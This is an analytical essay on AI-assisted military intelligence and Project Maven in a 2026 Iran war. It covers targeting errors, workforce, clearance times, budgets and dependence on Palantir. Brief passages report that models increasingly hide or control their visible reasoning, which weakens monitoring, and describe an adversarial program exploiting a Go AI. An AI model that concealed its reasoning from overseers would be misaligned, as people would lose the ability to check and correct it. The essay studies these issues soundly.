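These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An error may have begun in an old database, passed through Maven as a recommendation, and reached officers who trusted it because the system was supposed to have combined everything. In that case the false target did not originate with AI, but AI may have made people less likely to question it. Only the Pentagon's findings could settle this. The military began an independent investigation in March, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported pressure from Congress in July to release the findings. The Pentagon had not published them by late November.

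If the official who spoke to the Associated Press is right, somebody in the government knew that the building was a school, but the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. That would support what Weinbaum and Shanahan say about disconnected data, but count against what they say about speed, which had little to offer here because the building could not move. An attacker has a military reason to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can disperse, but can still check the targets slowly beforehand. Ten analysts could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 known targets in a little over six working days.

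That calculation assumes that the analysts exist and know what to look for. Shanahan suspected that Central Command had too few targeting experts. He thought software could help with this kind of check, for example by flagging that Google Maps shows a school at the coordinates. So the same technology could have made the strike less likely if somebody had asked for that feature and acted on the warning.

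### Whether speed brought success

Officials have a reasonable case that the system worked. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Earlier commanders would have wanted the ability to find and hit that many targets.

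By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Feldstein told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Shanahan is also sceptical of counting targets, and said ten might be enough if they were the right ten.

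The outcome of the war is a poor test of the software, because politicians chose to fight and set the aims. The United States might have done no better without Maven, and might have done worse. But the war weakens the premise that the faster side gains an advantage. Shanahan said Iran had decided from the start to give up the conventional contest, which it knew it would lose, and wage an economic war with thousands of cheap drones that apparently had no AI. American forces were probably well inside Iran's OODA loop in the air and at sea. That advantage mattered less in the economic war, where Iran could choose from a great many vulnerable targets. Stanley conceded that the department had underestimated how long wars last and was not good at planning supplies for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

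Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on AI and autonomy at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the government on civilian harm, is more concerned about what happens after a strike. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up such errors. The biggest risk, he said, is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If one target in a hundred were wrong, 13,000 strikes would include 130 mistakes, and a military that didn't look for them would carry the same assumptions into the next campaign. Feldstein cited reports of an error rate of around 10% for Israel's AI targeting in Gaza, but no one outside the government knows the American rate in Iran.

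Without such figures, it is hard to say whether Maven makes strikes more or less accurate. Shabibi finds no evidence that it has reduced harm, which is a fair answer to officials who claim it has. It doesn't show that AI has increased harm, however. Shanahan wants the military to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together, since people make plenty of mistakes too. This is probably the most useful proposal about Maven, and the department could make the comparison with records it should already have.

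Brennan, who credits AI with real advantages in the war, argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they need a way to tell weak recommendations from strong ones, and knowing the age of the underlying data would be a good start. They also need enough time to check, and commanders who accept delays on some targets.

### Black boxes

Weinbaum and Shanahan support their worry about black boxes with two examples from 2017: AI systems that created a language programmers could not read, and systems that taught themselves game tactics people "cannot comprehend".

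The language example is weaker than it sounds. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes how Facebook researchers trained chatbots to negotiate over how to divide items such as books, hats and balls. When two bots practised against each other, the program rewarded good deals but not normal English, and they drifted into repetitive phrases. The researchers kept the language readable by holding one bot fixed while the other learned. The case shows that a system can drop anything its training does not reward, including being understandable to people, but it doesn't show that the bots had anything complicated to say.

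AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a better example. It learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It played some sequences that people had worked out over centuries and others that were new to them.

But "cannot comprehend" turned out to be too strong. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions and tried more new moves after superhuman programs arrived. Schut and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a related program that also plays chess. They extracted concepts from its network and taught them to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on positions that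 required those concepts.

Intelligence analysts can't count on learning the way a Go player can, by trying a strange move thousands of times and seeing who wins. An officer who approves a strange target gets one result, and may never learn whether the decision was right. The early Maven software was also easier to check than the current system. If a program labels a shape in a video as a truck, an analyst can look at the shape, but if a language model helps to rank 300 targets, there may be no single piece of evidence that shows whether the order is correct. Shanahan said he was not convinced that the Pentagon was evaluating such models independently before using them in combat.

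Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models can write out their reasoning, but this advantage may be shrinking. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. The institute thinks other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. A model's written explanation for a target recommendation is therefore some evidence of how it reached the answer, but an officer shouldn't treat it as a complete record.

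### Over-reliance and human speed

Weinbaum and Shanahan describe two ways that relying on technology could fail. A low-tech enemy, such as one in the mountains of Afghanistan, might produce too little data for the systems to work with. A more capable rival might blind the systems or feed them false data. They therefore want the agencies to keep people skilled in older methods.

Iran fits neither case exactly. It produced plenty of data and still did well with simple weapons. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that Iran also attacked American radars and communications. A drone struck an Amazon data centre as well. A military that depends on data gives its enemies more targets like these.

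Systems that normally perform far better than people can also be deceived. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit blind spots in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played poorly by ordinary standards, and people could learn its main trick. An adversary that can find a weakness and test it repeatedly can cause trouble without having better AI than the United States.

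Weinbaum and Shanahan have also raised concerns about control of AI outside the essay. In a 2016 commentary, Weinbaum complained that nobody in the intelligence agencies was responsible for the risks of AI. In February 2026, Shanahan supported limits on the use of language models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons but, as he explained to a panel, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and two senior reviews for systems that select their own targets.

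The essay ends with the question of whether countries will slow their machines "to the speed of human thought" or pursue AI to the fullest, for fear that adversaries will do so first. Shanahan's later position suggests that this is too stark a choice. He still wants AI throughout military analysis, but he would keep today's language models out of weapons that choose their own targets. His position is compatible with the essay's idea of automatic responses within approved limits, since simpler and better-tested software could carry those out. It also fits what happened in Iran, where seconds mattered for a warning to a cockpit, but a decision about a building on a list could have taken an extra half-hour.

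The fear of falling behind is harder to deal with. Shanahan said Chinese participants in unofficial talks had heard so much about American AI in Iran that they now assumed the United States would use it everywhere, including in nuclear forces. Americans told them this was wrong, but, he said, "the headlines are the headlines".

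## Analysts, hiring and procurement

Weinbaum and Shanahan compare the analytic workforce to an industrial production line. One analyst watches drone video, another works on intercepted calls, and each passes reports to someone who has to combine them. Their fourth recommendation is to move some of these analysts into all-source analysis, in teams that work with other agencies and allies. They add that layering data is only "a decent start". A map that shows both a truck and a phone call doesn't show whether the caller was in the truck.

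Agencies can only make this move if machines take over much of the single-stream work, since otherwise nobody would be left to watch the video. Weinbaum and Shanahan call the arrangement human-machine teaming, in which software handles volume and people handle judgement. For 24 hours of drone video of a road, it could work like this:

1. Software examines every frame, marks each vehicle, and records its type, position and time.
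2. It follows vehicles from frame to frame and flags clips that match the analyst's request, such as trucks that stop at a certain house.
3. The analyst watches the flagged clips, rejects the false alerts and compares the rest with other sources.
4. The analyst judges what the visits probably mean and reports this with a level of confidence.
5. Engineers use the analyst's corrections to train the next version of the software.

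If the software flags 40 clips of 30 seconds each, the analyst watches 20 minutes of video instead of 24 hours. But if nobody looks at the rest, nobody will notice what the software missed. An analyst who also watched a random 1% of the remaining footage, about 14 minutes, would learn over time how often the software overlooks common things like trucks, but would learn little about rare ones from such a small sample.

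### Breadth and depth

Weinbaum and Shanahan ask how the workforce should balance breadth and depth, but don't answer. An analyst who has studied one country's radars for ten years may recognise a new signal that a generalist would ignore. But the generalist may notice that the signal first appeared on the day a convoy left its base. All-source teams also need specialists to tell them when a source is misleading.

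Some evidence comes from *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018), a RAND report published two months after the essay. It describes how agencies move staff to a crisis. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the military command in Baghdad filled much of its intelligence centre with reservists who knew little about Iraq and often had marginal analytic skills, so the centre had to rely on experts elsewhere. Richard Baffa, who co-wrote the report, had been the centre's senior intelligence officer.

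When Russia intervened in Syria in 2015, defence intelligence organisations instead formed a virtual task force. It met daily by video and published a joint summary that drew on each organisation's expertise. Weinbaum and colleagues thought this worked extremely well. The example suggests that a team can have breadth without every member being a generalist. The comparison is imperfect, though, because following a Russian deployment from a distance is easier than supporting a commander during an occupation.

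### What is left for people

Five months after the essay, Zachery Tyson Brown, an intelligence analyst and Army veteran, divided the work between analysts and AI more clearly. In *What Would You Say You Do Here?*, Brown (2018) compared analysts to stockbrokers, who lost much of their business as middlemen once customers could trade online. He expected that within a few years AI would replace analysts who mainly sift data, for example by editing spreadsheets and writing situation reports. He thought making sense of events would remain "uniquely human", so analysts should stop thinking of themselves as producers of reports and start helping officials understand what is going on.

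The first half of this forecast was about right as a claim about technology, since language models can now read thousands of documents and draft a situation report in minutes. The second half is less accurate today, because the models can also propose explanations for events and argue against those explanations, which is a large part of making sense of anything. Brown's description of the algorithms of 2018 as "greedy, shallow, and brittle" no longer fits the best systems.

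Many of the advantages people still have over machines come from their position rather than from a kind of thinking that machines can't do. An analyst can ask a general which decision is coming up, or ask the officer who recruited an informant whether the informant has lied before. An agency can also hold the analyst responsible for a bad judgement. Brown's advice to work more closely with the people who use intelligence is therefore more convincing than his reason for it.

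Having software sift intelligence creates a problem for training. Sifting is dull, but it teaches new analysts what an ordinary week looks like and how sources go wrong. If software does all of it, in ten years agencies may not have enough experienced people to check the software. Weinbaum and Shanahan want training to emphasise synthesis and creativity, but they don't explain how analysts will learn to synthesise material they have never handled.

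Weinbaum and colleagues come closer to an answer by suggesting that analysts should have to work in foundational intelligence before promotion to mid-level jobs. Foundational intelligence is basic knowledge of things like a foreign army's equipment, organisation and bases, so the work would give juniors a solid grounding. However, in the same report they praise the Defense Intelligence Agency for using data science to build this knowledge without a large workforce. If an agency automated the work completely, juniors could no longer learn by doing it.

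Trainees could judge a sample of cases before seeing the machine's answer, then discuss the differences with a senior analyst. Old cases with known outcomes would be especially useful. The exercise would use some of the time that automation saves, so managers under pressure would be tempted to cut it. Still, trainees probably don't need to watch the 6 to 11 hours of video a day that Shanahan complained about.

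### Standards for machine-assisted analysis

Weinbaum and Shanahan also call for tradecraft standards for machine intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 already sets nine for human analysts, who must, for example, describe their sources and the weaknesses of those sources. The agencies adopted common standards after the September 11 attacks and their own mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes.

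An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues for extending this to AI. Analysts would record what data went into a model, what prompts they used and why they chose that model, so that another analyst could try to repeat the work. They would also need to record the model's exact version, since suppliers update their models often. Even the same version may give different answers to the same prompt.

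The article also calls for standards for using AI to test competing hypotheses. Suppose trucks leave a base. An analyst lists possible explanations, such as an exercise, an attack or a routine transfer, checks each piece of evidence against each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. This is slow work, so a person may stop at three explanations, while software could test fifty. But if one model proposes the explanations, selects the evidence and scores the results, the same blind spot can affect every step. A second model would help only if it had different blind spots, and a person who hasn't seen the first result may be a better check.

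The Cipher Brief article also makes the good point that a polished map can look more certain than the intelligence behind it, and that the existing standards barely cover visual media. Its complaint that relevance to decision-makers comes fifth among the nine standards is less convincing, since the order of a list is weak evidence of what analysts actually do. A recent directive on AI has begun to address record-keeping, although the article says much remains to be done.

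### Hiring and clearances

The fifth recommendation is to overhaul how the agencies hire, budget and buy. Weinbaum and Shanahan worried that a data scientist's skills might go out of date during two years or more of recruitment and security clearance.

The Performance Accountability Council, the government body that oversees vetting reform, reported that background investigations were the fastest in over a decade in its progress report, the *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*. The council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* says the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the investigations, reduced its caseload by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000.

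But applicants also wait for adjudication, when an official decides whether the investigation's findings justify a clearance. ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site, reports start-to-finish times for contractors, and Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, reports them for the whole government. Newer DCSA figures, also from ClearanceJobs, list investigation and adjudication times separately.

| What the figure measures | Secret | Top Secret |
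|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 44 days | 57 days |
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole process, contractors, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Investigation, average of all cases, newer figures | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication, average of all cases, newer figures | 117 days | 126 days |

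In the newer figures, adjudication takes longer than investigation, so hiring more investigators would not fix the larger delay. The whole process for a Top Secret clearance averages 243 days, well under the two years in the essay, but the essay's estimate included recruitment, and intelligence agencies often add their own checks, such as polygraph tests. Clearance times have probably improved but remain long. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* says that the time for the full process "remains high" but has started to fall.

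These numbers may be unreliable. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20%, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. The data were from 2024, before the recent gains. GAO also found that agencies do not measure some of the time at the start of the process. Jones noticed that two official reports on the same quarter gave different government-wide figures for Secret clearances, first 104 days and then 92, with no explanation.

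Weinbaum and Shanahan also complain that hiring for mid-career jobs favors government experience over technical work in companies or universities. A December 2024 law pushed federal agencies to test applicants' skills instead of relying on their credentials. But the law covers the competitive civil service, and the main intelligence agencies hire mostly outside it, so it probably changed little for them.

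Weinbaum and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies bring in outside knowledge by hiring analysts with data science skills, keeping academics with security clearances on call and using contractors in emergencies. Agencies could also maintain small crisis teams of people who are good at briefing, writing, computing and managing intelligence collection, with subject experts joining once a crisis begins. Outsiders on call would help most with countries that few analysts study, since the agencies devote most of their effort to China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and violent extremism. Weinbaum and colleagues base these proposals on their own experience and a workshop of RAND researchers, and don't test them in the report.

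On security, the report focuses on who does the work rather than how long clearances take. After Chelsea Manning's and Edward Snowden's leaks and two mass shootings at military sites, agencies made counterintelligence officers responsible for insider threats, often without adding staff. Weinbaum and colleagues want separate senior officials to run security so that counterintelligence officers can concentrate on catching spies and terrorists. Separating the jobs matters more if agencies share data as widely as the essay recommends. But spies are often insiders, so the two offices would have to share their suspicions promptly. Weinbaum and colleagues accept that small departments may need one official for both jobs.

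### Budgets and contracts

The third obstacle is the budget. The Pentagon plans its spending years ahead, but Congress often fails to pass a budget on time and instead adopts a continuing resolution, which generally holds spending at the previous year's level and blocks new programmes. Weinbaum and Shanahan wrote that this made a budget strategy "a hope rather than a regular occurrence".

In 2022 the Pentagon was dividing up Project Maven and wanted to transfer parts of it to the new Chief Digital and AI Office. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy head, blamed a continuing resolution for delaying the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

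This obstacle remains. In March 2024 a commission created by Congress recommended replacing the Pentagon's budget process and allowing some new programmes to start under stopgap funding, known as continuing resolutions. The Pentagon then operated under these resolutions for all of fiscal 2025, and fiscal 2026 began with a government shutdown.

Fourth, Weinbaum and Shanahan object to awarding contracts to the lowest "technically acceptable" bid. Under this method, officials set a minimum standard and the cheapest bid that meets it wins, even if another bid is much better. That works for office chairs, but when buying software that detects vehicles, a slightly more expensive program with half as many false alarms could easily save more in analysts' time than it costs.

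Congress had already told the department in 2016 to avoid this method for information technology services where practicable, and the department added the restrictions to its purchasing rules in 2019. The rules have improved since the essay was published, but practice may change more slowly, because a contracting officer can defend choosing the cheapest bid more easily than paying more for quality. Weinbaum and Shanahan were right to ask for better-trained contracting officers as well as new rules.

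By 2026 the more prominent complaint was that the Pentagon was choosing a supplier without any bids. In a memo signed on August 4 with the subject line "Funding Palantir", Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services by the end of March 2027. The memo cites none of the legal grounds for skipping a competition, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* that the department called such memos "standard practice" but gave no examples involving other companies.

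Feinberg's memo is not a contract, so officials could still give a justification later. It credits Palantir with helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, but doesn't say which products the money is for, so the money should not be counted as spending on Maven. The memo does show that buying quickly can conflict with buying on evidence of quality, both of which the essay called for.

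### Maven as a test of scaling

The last obstacle is that innovation offices produce good results with a small part of the budget but stall when agencies try to use their work widely. Maven is the obvious test case, and it did reach wide use. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By March 2026 every combatant command used it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A Pentagon official told Harper's conference audience that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

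On March 9, Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing" (DefenseScoop, 2026). A programme of record is safer under a continuing resolution because it already exists, but it may still be unable to grow. This could limit Maven's expansion, as the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to give more people access.

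Maven has also spread well beyond intelligence. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps expanded its licences on October 1. But the number of users doesn't show how often people use the system, how well they understand it or whether their decisions improve. Maven also had two unusual advantages, a war and the support of senior officials. Its growth shows that an innovation project can scale, but this took about nine years, and projects with less support may still stall.

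Computing power could limit further growth. James Mazol, a senior research official, told the same conference that the department can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. Harper reports that the department has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. Weinbaum and Shanahan called for global cloud systems suited to AI, but didn't discuss a shortage of secure computers to run them on.

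Maven's success has also made the Pentagon dependent on Palantir. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This is partly what Weinbaum and Shanahan wanted, since analysts no longer have to copy data between incompatible systems. But every system Maven replaces makes it harder for the Pentagon to leave and strengthens Palantir's position in price negotiations.

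The department has some experience changing suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials in September described a rapid move of all classified AI work away from Anthropic, whose model Claude had been part of Maven. Replacing Palantir would probably be much harder. A language model is one component, and staff can replace it if the connections are standard, though they must repeat the testing. Palantir's platform contains the connections themselves, and 100,000 people are used to working with it. Open interfaces, which the essay recommended and the Pentagon now requires in AI purchases, would make a change easier only if another company could run the same work through them.

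### From Shanahan's centre to the Super Intelligence Office

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which is responsible for Maven, combined Shanahan's old centre with the Defense Digital Service and an analytics office. Four people have led it since 2022, and for about three months in early 2025 it had no permanent chief. Such turnover makes it hard to complete reforms that take years.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to refer to AI as "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not mean the office has systems more intelligent than people. Stanley said the office's programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

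The redesigned website names only Stanley and his principal deputy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November the Pentagon would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, and that an anonymous source said Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer did. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Maven may have a director whom the department declines to name, which would be less serious than a vacancy. Either way, Congress and the public have a harder time finding out who is answerable for a system that helps select targets.
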